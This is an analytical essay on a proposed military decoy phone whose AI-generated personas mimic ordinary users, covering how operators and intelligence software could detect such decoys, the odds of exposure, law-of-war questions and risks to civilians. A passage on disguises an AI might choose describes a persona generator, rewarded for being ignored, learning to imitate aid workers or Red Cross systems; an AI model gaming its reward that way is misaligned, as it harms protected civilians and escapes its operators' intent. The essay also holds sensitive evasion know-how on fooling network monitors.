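Ana's and Ben's personalities mostly affect their calls and messages and how they spend the evening, and a few numbers can describe these differences. Suppose Ana averages six calls a day and Ben averages one. If the software draws each day's number of calls at random around those averages (from a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for counting independent events), Ben will make no calls on about 37% of days and Ana on about one day in 400. An analyst with only metadata can't tell whether Ana's average was chosen because her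 persona was described as "outgoing" or was taken from a real person's records. Records would be the better source, because they also show how the number of calls varies from day to day.

To imitate the cancelled dinner, the software couldn't draw every event independently, because a text and a return call would then rarely fall five minutes apart. A simple rule would fix that, such as having 40% of texts get an answer within ten minutes. A language model could do it too, and would take the cancellation into account, but the operator would see much the same records either way.

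A language model would be more useful on unusual days. If the carrier fell ill on a Tuesday and the box stayed in the flat, a model based only on weekday averages would still produce office-day activity, including Ana's burst of messages before a meeting that she can't attend. A language model could generate a story in which Ben has a fever and Ana is working from home, then leave Ben's phone idle until noon and have Ana call the office. It could also keep Wednesday's activity consistent with that story.

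Such days are a minority. Santos and colleagues cite a 2013 study that found a small set of recurring routes between places can account for up to 90% of people's weekday movement patterns. Simple statistical methods could therefore generate most of what Ana and Ben do, and a language model could plan the exceptions.

Neither method provides the other person in a call, such as the friend who called about dinner. The friend's call has to come from a second phone with its own believable history. That phone could belong to a persona in another box or to a real person who has agreed to help.

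## What would give a decoy phone away, and would it still help?

Ana and Ben's invented lives could be believable and their phone network activity could still look fake, because they share one device with a single radio and battery. Some of the resulting flaws would take an analyst months to notice, while others could show up the first time the device connects.

### Weak points

Personas that share a box are always together, while real colleagues who share a flat sometimes separate, for instance when one of them visits a parent. Suppose that even an unusually close pair is in different cells at some point on half of all days. Their chance of staying together for 14 days in a row is then 0.5¹⁴, or one in 16,384. An analyst searching for phones that travel together could therefore become suspicious of Ana and Ben within a couple of weeks.

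The officer carrying the device probably has a real phone too. If the device runs four personas, five phones would appear to move around the city together, which is much rarer than a single foreign phone and could make the officer easier to find.

A decoy's radio could also give it away. When a phone connects, it sends the network a list of its hardware's capabilities, which varies by model. *Preventing SIM Box Fraud Using Device Model Fingerprinting* describes fingerprints built from more than 31,000 of these features. The fingerprints were mostly distinct among 85 smartphones. The method ignores the IMEI because it is easy to fake. If a persona's IMEI belongs to a Samsung phone but its radio behaves like an industrial modem, the operator could notice on the first day.

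A new SIM has no history, but that proves little by itself, since tourists and new customers use new SIMs all the time. Several SIMs that were first used in the same week and spend every night in the same cell would look odd. The military could give them a history by running the personas for months before it needs them, though someone would have to look after the boxes all that time.

The personas also need people to talk to. If they call only each other, they form a closed group, unlike real friends, who also call their employers and dentists. If the personas call strangers, few will call back.

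Finally, a break in routine can give decoys away. With a 36-hour battery, a box without mains power needs about 20 charges in a 30-day month, and if one is late, all its personas go offline in the same minute. A unit's move is even harder to explain. If the boxes go with the unit, several supposedly unconnected people change their home and workplace on the same day. If the boxes stay behind, they can cover the unit's departure, but someone has to stay to charge them and carry them around.

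### SIM boxes

Phone operators have years of experience with a similar device called a SIM box, a set of radio modules and SIM cards that receives calls over the internet and passes them on as local mobile calls. Fraudsters use it to avoid the fees for connecting international calls. This fraud cost operators an estimated $3.11 billion in 2021, according to *SigN* (Kouam, Viana and colleagues, 2025).

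Early SIM boxes were easy to catch because their SIMs made many calls, received none and hardly moved. *Bypass Fraud Detection* (2017) describes a classifier that correctly classified 98.7% of accounts in a dataset of 2,126 fraudulent and 4,289 legitimate ones. It wrongly flagged 20 legitimate accounts. Fraudsters made up a third of that dataset, far more than on a real network, so an operator would get many more false alarms for every box it caught. Kouam and colleagues put the average accuracy of published methods that use call records at 94.5%.

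SIM-box makers responded with "human behavior simulation", features that keep the number and timing of calls within human limits and make a SIM appear to move between cells. *Battle of Wits* (Kouam, Viana and Tchana, 2024) modelled the contest between this kind of imitation and its detection, and found that the imitation often escaped detectors that rely on call records. This is encouraging for the decoy phone, because commercial SIM boxes already have such features and the detectors they evade use the operator's own records.

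However, imitating movement left a new clue. To make a SIM seem to travel, a fraudster leaves it in one place and links it over the internet to radio modules in different parts of a city. Whenever a device joins a network, its SIM has to answer a cryptographic challenge. If the SIM is somewhere else, the challenge and the answer have to travel over the internet, which delays the reply.

Kouam and colleagues measured the delay on a 4G test network in a shielded room, using 12 phones and 7 SIM boxes from two manufacturers. Each device connected 50 times.

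| Device | Average time to answer the challenge |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phones | 58 to 85 milliseconds, depending on the model |
| SIM boxes with the SIM inside | 71 to 72 milliseconds |
| Portech SIM boxes with a remote SIM | 1,640 milliseconds |
| Hybertone SIM boxes with a remote SIM | 2,123 milliseconds |

Better engineering could shorten the delay, but Kouam and colleagues estimate that a remote SIM would still take at least twice as long as a phone. They also checked phones on a live network and found that even a poor signal slowed them far less than a remote SIM does.

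The designers of a decoy phone therefore face a trade-off. If the SIMs are inside the box, the device passes the timing test, but its personas can't be in different places. If several boxes share SIMs over the internet, Ana can go to the cinema while Ben stays at home, but an operator can detect them both by timing the answers.

Operators have made little use of hardware fingerprints so far. Kouam and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of running the method across a network, where each of the hundreds or thousands of cell towers would need an up-to-date list of phone models. An intelligence service interested in one embassy district would have less difficulty, because it would need to check only a few towers. The timing test, a new method proposed by Kouam and colleagues, should be easier to adopt across a whole network, because 4G equipment already uses timers for these exchanges.

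Fraud also gives operators a commercial reason to look for odd devices. A fraud department that isn't looking for spies could still cut off Ana's SIM because it looked automated. But a persona that makes a few calls a day is much less conspicuous than a SIM that carries other people's calls all day.

### HAYSTAC

The US government has also paid researchers to work on both sides of this contest. In May 2023, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced the HAYSTAC programme in *IARPA Kicks Off New Research Program to Detect Changes in Movement Patterns* (2023). IARPA, which funds advanced research for US intelligence agencies, runs HAYSTAC with Deloitte and Novateur Research Solutions as the main contractors.

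In HAYSTAC's repeated trials, teams simulate a large population going about its normal life, then insert the movements of people carrying out a particular activity. Rival teams try to pick out the inserted movements. According to IARPA's *HAYSTAC* page, the programme aims for systems that can find 80% of anomalous activity and generate activity that is "only 10% detectable".

How hard the second target is to meet depends heavily on the false alarm rate. Flagging one person in ten at random would find about 10% of the inserted movements, but a detector that finds 10% while flagging only one ordinary person in 10,000 is very good, because each flag multiplies the odds that a person is an insertion by 1,000. IARPA says it will also measure false alarms, but doesn't publish its target rate.

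IARPA's description sets out goals but contains no trial results. A fact sheet the agency revised in June 2025, also titled *HAYSTAC* (2025), contains none either. The programme is due to last 44 months, so it will end around January 2027 if it started when it was announced.

Novateur and its university partners have published one simulated population. *NUMOSIM* (Stanford, He and colleagues, 2024) describes 200,000 simulated residents of Los Angeles over eight weeks. A model trained on a US travel survey generated their activities. The residents behave normally for the first four weeks, but in the last four, about 380 of them do something out of character, such as visiting a new place in the middle of the night or going every weekend to a place they used to visit once a month.

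The researchers tried three neural networks and one simple statistical test on this population. The statistical test checked whether each person visited each place about as often in the second month as in the first. Each score below is the probability that a detector ranks a random anomalous case above a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Finding unusual stops | Finding unusual people |
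|---|---|---|
| RioBusData (neural network) | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| STOD (neural network) | 0.594 | 0.518 |
| GM-VSAE (neural network) | Not applicable | 0.507 |
| Simple visit-rate test | 0.906 | 0.646 |

The neural networks were at a slight disadvantage in this comparison because other researchers had designed them for buses and taxis. Still, the result suggests that an adversary may not need advanced AI to notice when a phone starts going to new places. Finding the right people was much harder. Averaged over different thresholds, fewer than 2% of the people the simple test flagged had done anything unusual. That is about nine times better than picking people at random, but it would leave an analyst with a long list of innocent people.

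*Modeling Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty for Human Mobility and Anomaly Detection* (2024) describes a stronger detector, built by Wen, Cao and colleagues at Novateur and Carnegie Mellon University. During training, the software hides stops in a person's record and learns to predict them from the rest. It also estimates how predictable each person is, so an odd afternoon counts for less for a retiree with no fixed routine than for someone who works regular shifts. On the same kind of measure, it scored 3% to 15% better than other detectors when tested on Novateur's data. A later detector, *BeSTAD* (2025), also had IARPA funding.

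This approach suggests that a persona with an irregular life, such as a freelancer, could make more mistakes without being detected than an office worker could. The software also adjusts for how little data it has on a person. A new SIM might therefore be fairly safe from the software for the first few weeks, though not from an analyst who is looking for new SIMs.

### Telling invented people from real ones

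All of these detectors look for odd behaviour, and an invented person may never do anything odd. A persona that leaves home at 8:20 every day will not trigger an alarm about a change in routine, but an analyst might wonder why its schedule never varies.

Most of the evidence on how well software can tell invented movements from real ones is indirect, because researchers often check whether a simulated population looks realistic as a whole. Stanford and colleagues' model, for example, had to match the real distribution of start times and the number of activities in a day. A simulation can pass this kind of check even if many of its individual residents are implausible.

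The Shanghai experiment by Santos and colleagues offers a better clue. AgentSociety's error in how long residents stayed in one place was 18 times as large as the difference between two groups of real people. An analyst could use a gap like that to build a detector. But the gap was between groups, and the analyst would have to judge individual phones, some of which belong to real people with unusual habits.

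### How small differences add up

There is a limit to how well any detector can do, however advanced its AI. Suppose an analyst has one phone's records and knows that the phone is equally likely to be real or a persona. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that a real phone produces the records *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the probability that a persona does. The best strategy is to choose whichever is larger, and it is right with probability

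½ Σ max(*P*, *Q*) = ½ + TV/2.

TV is the total variation distance, ½ Σ |*P* − *Q*|. It is 0 if real phones and personas behave identically and 1 if their records never overlap.

Suppose a real user makes a call on 50% of evenings and a persona does on 60%. The total variation distance between the two is 0.1, so if a phone is equally likely to belong to either, an analyst who sees one evening's calls can identify which it is at most 55% of the time.

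The analyst gets more evidence every day. If the days are independent, the analyst can add up their Kullback-Leibler divergences, which can't be done with total variation (TV) distances. The daily divergence, measured in nats, is *D* = Σ *Q* ln(*Q*/*P*). In this example, *D* = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02 nats. After *n* days the total is *nD*, and by Pinsker's inequality TV is at most √(*nD*/2).

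| Days of records | Highest accuracy Pinsker's inequality allows | Best possible accuracy in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 7 | 63% | 61% |
| 30 | 77% | 71% |
| 100 | No limit | 84% |
| 365 | No limit | 97% |

A persona that has to work for only one night reveals very little through its calling habits. Armies still use deceptions that short. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) recalls making a fake radio call from a command post at Pokrovsk, Ukraine, on the night of 5 January 2025, knowing that Russian forces were listening. Over a year, however, even one small mistake in its calling habits could give a persona away.

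Starting from equal odds favors the analyst, though. If only one phone in 10,000 is a persona, the analyst needs ln 9,999, or about 9.2 nats, of evidence just to reach even odds. At 0.02 nats a day, that takes about 460 days on average. If the analyst has already narrowed the search to ten phones, one of which is a persona, it takes about 110 days.

Running the same software in many boxes makes the decoys easier for an analyst to detect. If 30 personas all make calls slightly too often, one day of records from the whole group contains as much evidence as a month from one persona. The analyst would still need a reason to test those 30 phones together, such as a shared location.

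A real person's days aren't independent of each other either. If Ben calls his mother every Sunday, the analyst learns less from the fourth Sunday than from the first. But software that generates each day separately would leave out habits like that, and their absence would be a clue that the phone is a decoy.

The physical flaws matter more than the calling habits. If real pairs of close colleagues stay together on half of their days, two personas that never part give away ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of evidence that they are decoys every day, as much as the calling error gives away in five weeks. A company that spent its whole budget on more realistic personalities would leave the larger problem unfixed.

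### Is an imperfect decoy worth having?

A decoy can fail most of the time and still be useful. Suppose an enemy with one missile is looking for a headquarters among five possible sites, four of which have only decoys. If the enemy can't tell the sites apart, it has a 20% chance of hitting the headquarters.

Now suppose the enemy's analysts have a 75% chance of exposing each decoy site and never rule out the real one by mistake. They then choose at random among the remaining sites.

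| Decoy sites still believable | Probability | Chance of choosing the real site |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.6% | 100% |
| 1 | 42.2% | 50% |
| 2 | 21.1% | 33% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 20% |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives about a 61% chance that the enemy finds the headquarters. Without decoys, the enemy would find it every time, so even these poor decoys prevent that 39% of the time.

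A second missile changes the result a lot. With two missiles, the enemy has a 40% chance of hitting the headquarters if it can't recognise any decoys, but about a 90% chance if it has a 75% chance of exposing each one. The decoys are likely to be exposed together, since they would run the same software. If the enemy's analysts have a 75% chance of exposing all four decoy sites at once and otherwise expose none, one missile hits the headquarters 80% of the time.

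But analysts also misjudge real sites. If they wrongly dismiss the headquarters as a fake 10% of the time, the original 61% falls to about 55%.

These calculations leave out any harm from an exposed decoy. That is reasonable for a box in an empty building but not for a puck in an officer's pocket. Without the puck, the officer's phone is one among millions. Once the enemy can recognise the puck, it can search a whole city for devices that only American personnel are likely to carry. The solicitation's team and personal versions therefore carry very different risks, and a success rate that is good enough for an unattended site may be far too low for a device that someone carries.

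### Looking for decoys that aren't there

The possibility of decoys can also waste an adversary's time, even when there are none. The evidence comes from computer security. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes a case study of three professional "red teamers", people who break into networks to test their defences. They attacked a working research network four times, about six months apart, and explained their thinking aloud.

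- The first time, nobody told them that 19% of the machines on their part of the network were decoys. They aimed 83% of their attacks at the decoys. When the attacks failed, they blamed their typing or their tools.
- The second time, they knew about the decoys. They became more cautious, but could not identify or avoid them.
- The third time, the researchers told them there were decoys when there were none. The team spent a lot of time hunting for them, confidently labelled some real machines as fake and never worked out that every machine was real.
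- The fourth time, they also had the decoy system's user guide. They managed to avoid detection, but only with slower and older methods.

The third result is striking, but it comes from three people, and there is no figure for how much time they lost. There was no control group, and the same people took part each time, so having been fooled before may have made them more suspicious.

*The Tularosa Study*, a larger experiment by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, dealt with some of these problems. It assigned more than 130 red teamers to four groups, with or without decoys and with or without a warning that there might be deception. The test network had 50 real machines, plus 50 fake ones for the decoy groups.

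When decoys were present, 52% of commands went to them. Half of the machines were fake, so this is about the share expected if attackers couldn't tell the difference. Among participants who had decoys, those who were warned attacked twice as many decoys on average as those who weren't, and misidentified 45% more machines. Ferguson-Walter concludes that decoys don't have to be secret to work.

If that applies to phones, the Pentagon may already have benefited from making its solicitation public, because foreign analysts now have a reason to doubt what they see, even if no one builds the device. An analyst who finds 30 American phones at a remote site can no longer be sure that 30 Americans are there.

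But analysts who study phone records run much less risk of being detected than hackers do, because they can examine a suspected persona for months without anyone knowing. A hacker who touches a decoy can set off an alarm, and in the larger experiment every participant who faced decoys set one off before successfully attacking a real machine. The hackers also had only two days, and few correctly identified a decoy in that time.

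Lost time may also matter less to an agency that uses AI agents, because it can run more copies when it has more leads to check. Ferguson-Walter attributes the results to human limitations such as confusion and self-doubt, but software can compare millions of phones without becoming frustrated. The larger experiment was done before AI agents could do this work. AI agents can still draw the wrong conclusion from misleading data, but neither study tested them.

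The doubt could even backfire, because an analyst who has read about decoy phones in Military Times may start checking which phones always stay together.

### Testing the Pentagon's two goals

The minimum goal, defeating basic traffic analysis, would be fairly easy to test at a base with a few hundred phones. On randomly chosen days, a group would leave with its phones switched off, and personas would take their place. Analysts would then try to identify those days from hourly phone counts. The decoys would pass if the analysts did no better than chance. A fair test would also include days when the group left its phones switched on in the barracks, because the decoys ought to work better than this free method.

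Showing that decoys can defeat behavioural tracking by advanced AI, the final goal, requires a longer test among real phones. If a decoy's behaviour diverges from a real phone's by 0.02 nats a day, Pinsker's inequality limits a detector to 61% accuracy after five days, so passing a five-day exercise would prove little.

Testing a detector also takes a lot of phones. To be 95% confident that its false alarm rate is below one in 10,000, the testers would have to run it on about 30,000 real phones with no false alarms. If the detector also missed all 29 personas in a test, they could be 95% confident that it finds fewer than 10% of such personas. Each persona would have to be on a separate box, because two on the same box are likely to be caught together.

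The opposing team would need an operator's full records, including how each device behaves when it connects, or the test would miss the physical flaws. It should also know that decoys are in use and have a captured device to study. The red teamers did best when they had the user guide, and a real adversary will eventually get a lost or stolen device.

The number of personas the team exposes matters less than how often it finds the real officers and sites, compared with a trial without decoys. Personas that fool everyone don't help if the team can find an officer just as easily from the officer's own phone. The testers could then keep the records and run newer detectors on them a year later, as an adversary would.

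## Is it lawful, and whom could it harm?

A decoy phone that passed such a test could still be illegal to use, and it could get people who had no part in the fighting killed. Much depends on whom its personas imitate, where it is placed and whether there is a war. As of early December 2026, no lawyer, privacy group, phone operator or foreign government seems to have commented publicly on the plan, so anyone judging its legality has to start from older, more general rules.

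### Ruses and perfidy

The law of war lets armies trick each other, with a few exceptions. The main exception is perfidy, which means abusing the protections that the law gives. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. The textbook example is a soldier who raises a white flag and then shoots the people who come to accept the surrender.

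A ruse misleads the enemy without abusing a legal protection or breaking any other rule of war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists decoys and false information as examples.

The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Perfidy and ruses of war* breaks the ban on perfidy into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The deception concerns a protection that the law of war gives to a person, object or activity.
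2. It invites the enemy to rely on that protection.
3. The deceiver intends to betray that reliance.
4. The enemy dies or suffers injury as a result (or, on a broader view, falls into captivity).

An army that used fake civilian phones to lure an enemy drone to its destruction would not commit perfidy, because damage to property alone does not qualify.

The US signed the Protocol but never ratified it. It still has to follow customary law and a 1907 rule against killing or wounding the enemy "treacherously", and the Department of Defense's Law of War Manual guides US forces. The practical difference is that the ICRC considers it illegal for any country to capture an enemy by perfidy, while the US manual prohibits perfidy only when it is used to kill or wound.

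### Imitating soldiers

Decoy phones that imitate soldiers are lawful on any of these readings. Major William Biggerstaff of the US Naval War College, in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2022), examined a close parallel, the wooden rocket launchers that Ukraine built to attract Russian cruise missiles. Ukraine claimed no protection by using fake launchers, since everyone agrees that an enemy may attack real ones. The US manual's examples of lawful ruses include getting the enemy to waste resources and misleading it about where operations will take place.

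Ukraine has also used sound to imitate soldiers. New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025) reports that before an attack near Lyptsi in December 2024, drones dropped speakers behind Russian lines that played recordings of Ukrainian voices. A box that makes an empty barracks look occupied also imitates soldiers, but with phone signals.

Personas that imitate enemy soldiers are more legally doubtful. In the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese describe two readings of the rule on enemy insignia. The narrow reading forbids an army from using enemy insignia to support an attack. The broad reading also forbids using them to shield its own operations, which is the purpose of a decoy phone. It is also unclear whether phone records count as insignia.

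### Imitating civilians to hide soldiers

Ana and Ben, the two invented colleagues, would look like civilians to an analyst. The ICRC lists feigning civilian status as an example of perfidy, but the ban applies only when someone uses the pretence to kill, injure or capture. Kwik and Wiese conclude that software that disguises a military computer network as a civilian one seems permissible if it is purely defensive, like camouflage. By the same reasoning, an officer who uses two civilian personas as cover while sleeping in a hotel is not committing perfidy.

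Soldiers must also distinguish themselves from civilians when they fight. In practice, that rule concerns uniforms and openly carried weapons, and no treaty requires a soldier's phone to look military.

Some lawyers think the ban permits too much. Biggerstaff notes that a soldier may feign an injury to escape a battle, and quotes the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which describes a "permanent controversy" over pretences that don't directly kill, injure or capture anyone. *Law-of-War Perfidy* argues that states have defined perfidy ever more narrowly, in ways that suit legal advisers better than soldiers. *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses* finds that the current law fails in its purpose of preventing malicious claims to protection. These are good reasons to want a different rule, but they don't make defensive hiding illegal under the current one.

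The legal question is harder when the hidden soldiers go on to attack. Suppose 30 soldiers drive to a firing position while their devices make them look like commuters on a bus, and two hours later they open fire in uniform. The personas helped them get there, but it is unclear whether the pretence caused the resulting deaths. Biggerstaff says that perfidy requires a causal link, without saying how close it must be.

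Naval lawyers have a similar dispute about warships that change their lights at night to look like other vessels. Lee (2022) reports that the US naval handbook lists deceptive lighting as a lawful ruse, but that one critic calls it perfidy when a ship uses it to attack. The critic's reason is that the lighting invites the enemy to think the ship has protected status. By that reasoning, the soldiers in the example would at least have to drop their civilian personas before the attack. Even that might not satisfy a court if the enemy had let the bus through because it believed the passengers were civilians.

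### Imitating civilians to set an ambush

Suppose soldiers hide in an empty farmhouse and use 12 personas to make it look like a family gathering. An enemy commander has the farmhouse in range, sees the phones and holds fire because the law forbids attacks on civilians. A patrol goes to check on the family, and the hidden soldiers shoot at it. That meets all four conditions for perfidy.

The case is weaker if the patrol was only passing by and nobody had considered attacking the farmhouse. A defence lawyer could argue that the phones misled the patrol about danger rather than about anyone's legal protection, and that ambushes from hiding are lawful. A prosecutor would reply that the patrol came close because it thought the people inside were civilians, whom it had no right to attack. The prosecutor probably has the better argument if the soldiers chose civilian personas to draw the patrol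 close in this way.

Changing other details brings in the disagreements between lawyers:

- If the soldiers capture the patrol, they break the Protocol and, in the ICRC's view, customary law. In the US view, customary law may allow it.
- If they shoot and miss, a strict reading of Article 37 doesn't cover them. Biggerstaff reads the 1907 rule as also covering attempts to kill or wound.
- If the phones fool only the enemy's software, some lawyers would say there is no perfidy, because only a human can have "confidence" to betray.

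The last point matters for a device meant to fool AI. In the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), Kwik asks whether the answer changes when a commander uses the software's output to choose targets, and leaves the question open. In the farmhouse example, the human exception seems weak, because a person believed the software's label of the phones as civilian and held fire.

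### Disguises an AI might choose by itself

Using the red cross or the UN emblem as a disguise is illegal even if nobody gets hurt. Decoy phones could break this rule without anyone intending it. Kwik and Wiese warn that software trained to prevent attacks on a computer network could learn that enemies rarely attack the Red Cross and start to imitate its systems. They argue that the operator's ignorance would be no excuse.

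A persona generator could go wrong in the same way. If its designers reward it for personas that analysts ignore, it may learn to produce aid workers and hospital staff. Giving a phone a nurse's working hours is probably not misuse of an emblem, because the phone displays nothing that the law reserves for medical services. Making a device identify itself as the Red Cross's would be much closer to misuse. Lawyers still disagree about whether network addresses and metadata can count as protected signs.

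The simplest fix is to give the software a list of identities it must never use. The International Committee of the Red Cross is also developing a digital emblem backed by cryptographic certificates, which an impostor would struggle to copy.

### People near a decoy

An enemy fooled by a decoy into believing there are soldiers in a building may destroy that building. With four decoy sites that the enemy can't recognise, a single missile has only a 20% chance of hitting the real headquarters. But if the headquarters holds 40 soldiers and one decoy site is a block of flats with 60 residents, the block also has a 20% chance of being hit.

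| Where the four decoys are | Soldiers in the building hit, on average | Civilians in the building hit, on average |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 40 | 0 |
| All in empty buildings | 8 | 0 |
| One in the block of flats | 8 | 12 |

A decoy phone in a block of flats saves no more soldiers than one in an empty building, but it might be more convincing, because people keep their real phones at home overnight. The demand for realistic patterns of life therefore encourages planners to put decoys in inhabited places. A local driver or housekeeper hired to look after a decoy might not know what it does.

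Article 57 of the Protocol requires an attacker to do everything feasible to check that a target is military, and to cancel an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. The Department of Defense revised its manual in 2023 to recognise a duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. A group of American phones in a hotel is poor evidence of a military target on its own, since tourists and journalists carry them too.

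However, whether an attack is lawful depends on what the attacker could reasonably have known at the time. If a decoy makes a block of flats look like a major headquarters, the apparent military gain from striking it rises, and so does the number of civilian deaths an attacker could lawfully accept.

Under Article 58, the side that places the decoy must, as far as feasible, keep military objectives away from densely populated areas and protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks. It is debatable whether a phone-sized decoy is itself a military objective, but the rule's purpose clearly applies to an object designed to look like one. The US is not a party to this article either, though its own policy also calls for precautions to protect civilians.

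Lawyers are still working out when misleading an enemy's weapon makes the defender responsible for the harm. Kwik imagines an army that gives villagers toy turtles whose pattern causes an enemy's automated guns to misidentify them as rifles. The guns kill dozens of people. Because the army intended those deaths, Kwik treats handing out the turtles as an unlawful attack on civilians. By the same reasoning, a commander who put soldier personas in an inhabited building, hoping for a massacre that would embarrass the enemy, would also be unlawfully attacking civilians.

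Most cases would involve carelessness rather than a deliberate plan. In the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), William Boothby, a retired British air force lawyer, considers a state that deflects an incoming missile. He finds it hard to call this an attack by the defender unless the defender steers the missile at something else, and he leaves the cases in between unsettled. The owner of a decoy phone has even less control, because the enemy still chooses the target and fires. The owner would probably not count as the attacker, but could still have failed to take proper precautions. If the missile fell in a third country, it would also be unclear which state had illegally used force there.

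Planners could also make it appear that civilians are inside a real barracks, so that the enemy decides an attack would kill too many of them. Kwik asks whether this counts as using human shields. The tactic places no real civilians at the target, which is a strong reason to think it doesn't. But an enemy that has caught an army doing this may start to discount real civilians too.

People whose phones look like decoys face a similar danger. Two American aid workers who share a flat and a car would produce much the same records as Ana and Ben. If a security service has learned to treat such pairs as cover for US personnel, the aid workers could face arrest or worse. The people a persona calls may also attract suspicion, as the informants in Mexico City did because of their contact with an FBI official.

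### Foreign networks in peacetime

The law of war applies only during armed conflict, but the solicitation's warning about foreign networks is at least as relevant in peacetime. An officer on an ordinary trip abroad has to deal with the host country's telecom and espionage laws.

More than 150 countries require people to register a SIM card with proof of identity. Some go further, such as China, which has required a face scan for new phone numbers since December 2019. The US and Britain have no general registration law. An invented person has no identity document or face to show, so the choice of SIM matters.

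| SIM used by the persona | Likely legal problem in a country with registration | What the local operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| American SIM, roaming | Few under registration law | Another American visitor |
| Local SIM in the embassy's name | Probably none, though some countries limit the number per customer | Several phones with one official owner |
| Local SIM in a false name | Usually an offence | An ordinary local user |
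| Local SIM in a helper's name | Often an offence, and the helper may be the one punished | An ordinary local user |

The legal options are the least useful for hiding people. Roaming personas could still hide a real American among several apparent Americans, but they couldn't make anyone look local.

Since 2002, it has been a crime in Britain to change a handset's IMEI, its device identifier, without the manufacturer's permission. A box whose radios keep their original IMEIs would avoid this problem, but the network operator might then recognise that they aren't phones.

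International telecom law does little to settle whether the plan is lawful. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio use, leaves states "entire freedom" over their military radio installations, but it also recognises each state's right to regulate telecommunications on its own territory. The Vienna Convention on diplomatic relations requires embassies to get the host's consent before installing a wireless transmitter. Nobody applies that rule to a diplomat's ordinary cellphone, but a host could reasonably argue that it covers a box simulating four people.

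Diplomats must obey local law, but immunity protects them from prosecution, so the usual penalty would be expulsion. A contractor or a soldier on a private trip has no such immunity. No treaty bans peacetime spying in general, and a decoy phone collects no secrets, but a court in an unfriendly country may still treat using one as spying.

It is less clear whether unapproved decoys would violate the host country's sovereignty under international law. Governments disagree about this for cyber operations. Britain has said it sees no specific rule against intrusions that fall short of forbidden intervention, while France takes a stricter view. A persona on a paid subscription doesn't break into anything, so it would be a mild case even under strict rules. A device that disrupted the network or copied a real customer's identity would be more serious.

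A friendly host country could solve most of these problems by agreeing to the decoys. US forces in allied countries usually work under agreements that require them to respect local law and often cover communications. But getting consent would mean that more people knew about the decoys. If a ministry told its phone operators which subscribers were fake, an intruder such as Salt Typhoon could steal the list and use it to pick out the real people the decoys were meant to hide.

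### Companies, criminals and the police

Companies, which the solicitation suggests as a market, would face fewer legal problems using the decoys in the US than abroad. A US company could buy ten lines on a business account and let software use them, provided its contract with the operator allowed it. Federal law makes it a crime to use altered equipment to get phone service without authorisation, and it exempts authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies but not by companies. In a country with SIM registration, a company would have the same problem registering its invented employees as the Pentagon would have registering its personas.

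Criminals could use a phone that simulates a person's everyday activity without anyone touching it. Police have software that can trace a phone's movements over months, Military Times notes, and a gap in a phone's records can also be evidence. After four students were murdered in Moscow, Idaho, in 2022, police noted in an affidavit that the suspect's phone had stopped reporting to the network for about two hours around the time of the killings. A phone left at home with an AI agent sending messages would not have shown that gap.

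Criminals don't need a military decoy for that trick, however. AI agents can already operate ordinary phones, and fraudsters can buy SIM boxes that imitate human behaviour. In September 2025 the US Secret Service announced it had found more than 300 SIM servers and 100,000 SIM cards around New York. The Pentagon's project would probably help criminals only if it produced much better imitation and somebody sold or leaked the software. Police would still have cameras, car data and witnesses.

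The decoys could also harm innocent suspects. Phone records sometimes support an alibi, and juries will find them less persuasive once they know that software can fake the records of someone spending an evening at home. Decoys that the US military places in an allied country could also hinder ordinary police investigations there. Detectives who ask an operator for every phone near a crime scene might spend days looking for people who don't exist.

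### AI deception and the risk of war

In August 2026 Admiral Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, warned a special operations conference in Honolulu that hostile actors with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. He worried that doubt about what is true would weaken the US's ability to mount a united response to an attack, or to deter one. Defense One reported the speech in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, though the phrase "large conflict" appears only in the headline. Bradley was talking about fake content made by others, and did not mention decoy phones.

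A US counter-intelligence official told Defense One that deception made easy by AI would "undermine confidence in all intelligence gathering". The Pentagon's own decoys would cause foreign analysts the same problem, and their confusion could be dangerous for everyone. If they mistake personas for troops gathering near a border, their government may prepare for an attack that isn't coming. They may also learn to dismiss such gatherings as fake, in which case a real deployment meant to deter their government may fail.

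In spring 2026 the US military reportedly prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an AI chatbot misidentified materials on board. A source told CNN that this "almost started a war", according to *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026). The error was accidental and didn't involve phones, but decoy phones are designed to cause this kind of error in somebody else's software.

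The plan's small scale limits the danger. At two personas per box, faking a force of 10,000 soldiers would take 5,000 boxes, and satellite images would show no tents or vehicles. A few personas around an embassy or a small team are unlikely to start a war. The risk would grow if the same methods were built into software that could add thousands of false subscribers inside a network.

The counterargument is that hiding soldiers saves their lives. Maurin, who fought at Pokrovsk, recalls pretending to hold parts of the front while survivors left from elsewhere. Maurin now runs a company that makes decoys and so has an interest in the argument, but the example is a good one because the deception only had to work briefly and it got people out. Maurin also says that the effect of such tricks on automated analysis is a proposal and has not been observed in battle.

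The argument is weaker for a decoy in a city at peace, where hardly anyone is trying to kill the officer carrying it. There the decoy would usually help keep a meeting or routine secret. If the deception failed, the people most exposed could be the officer's neighbours and local contacts, who never agreed to take part.
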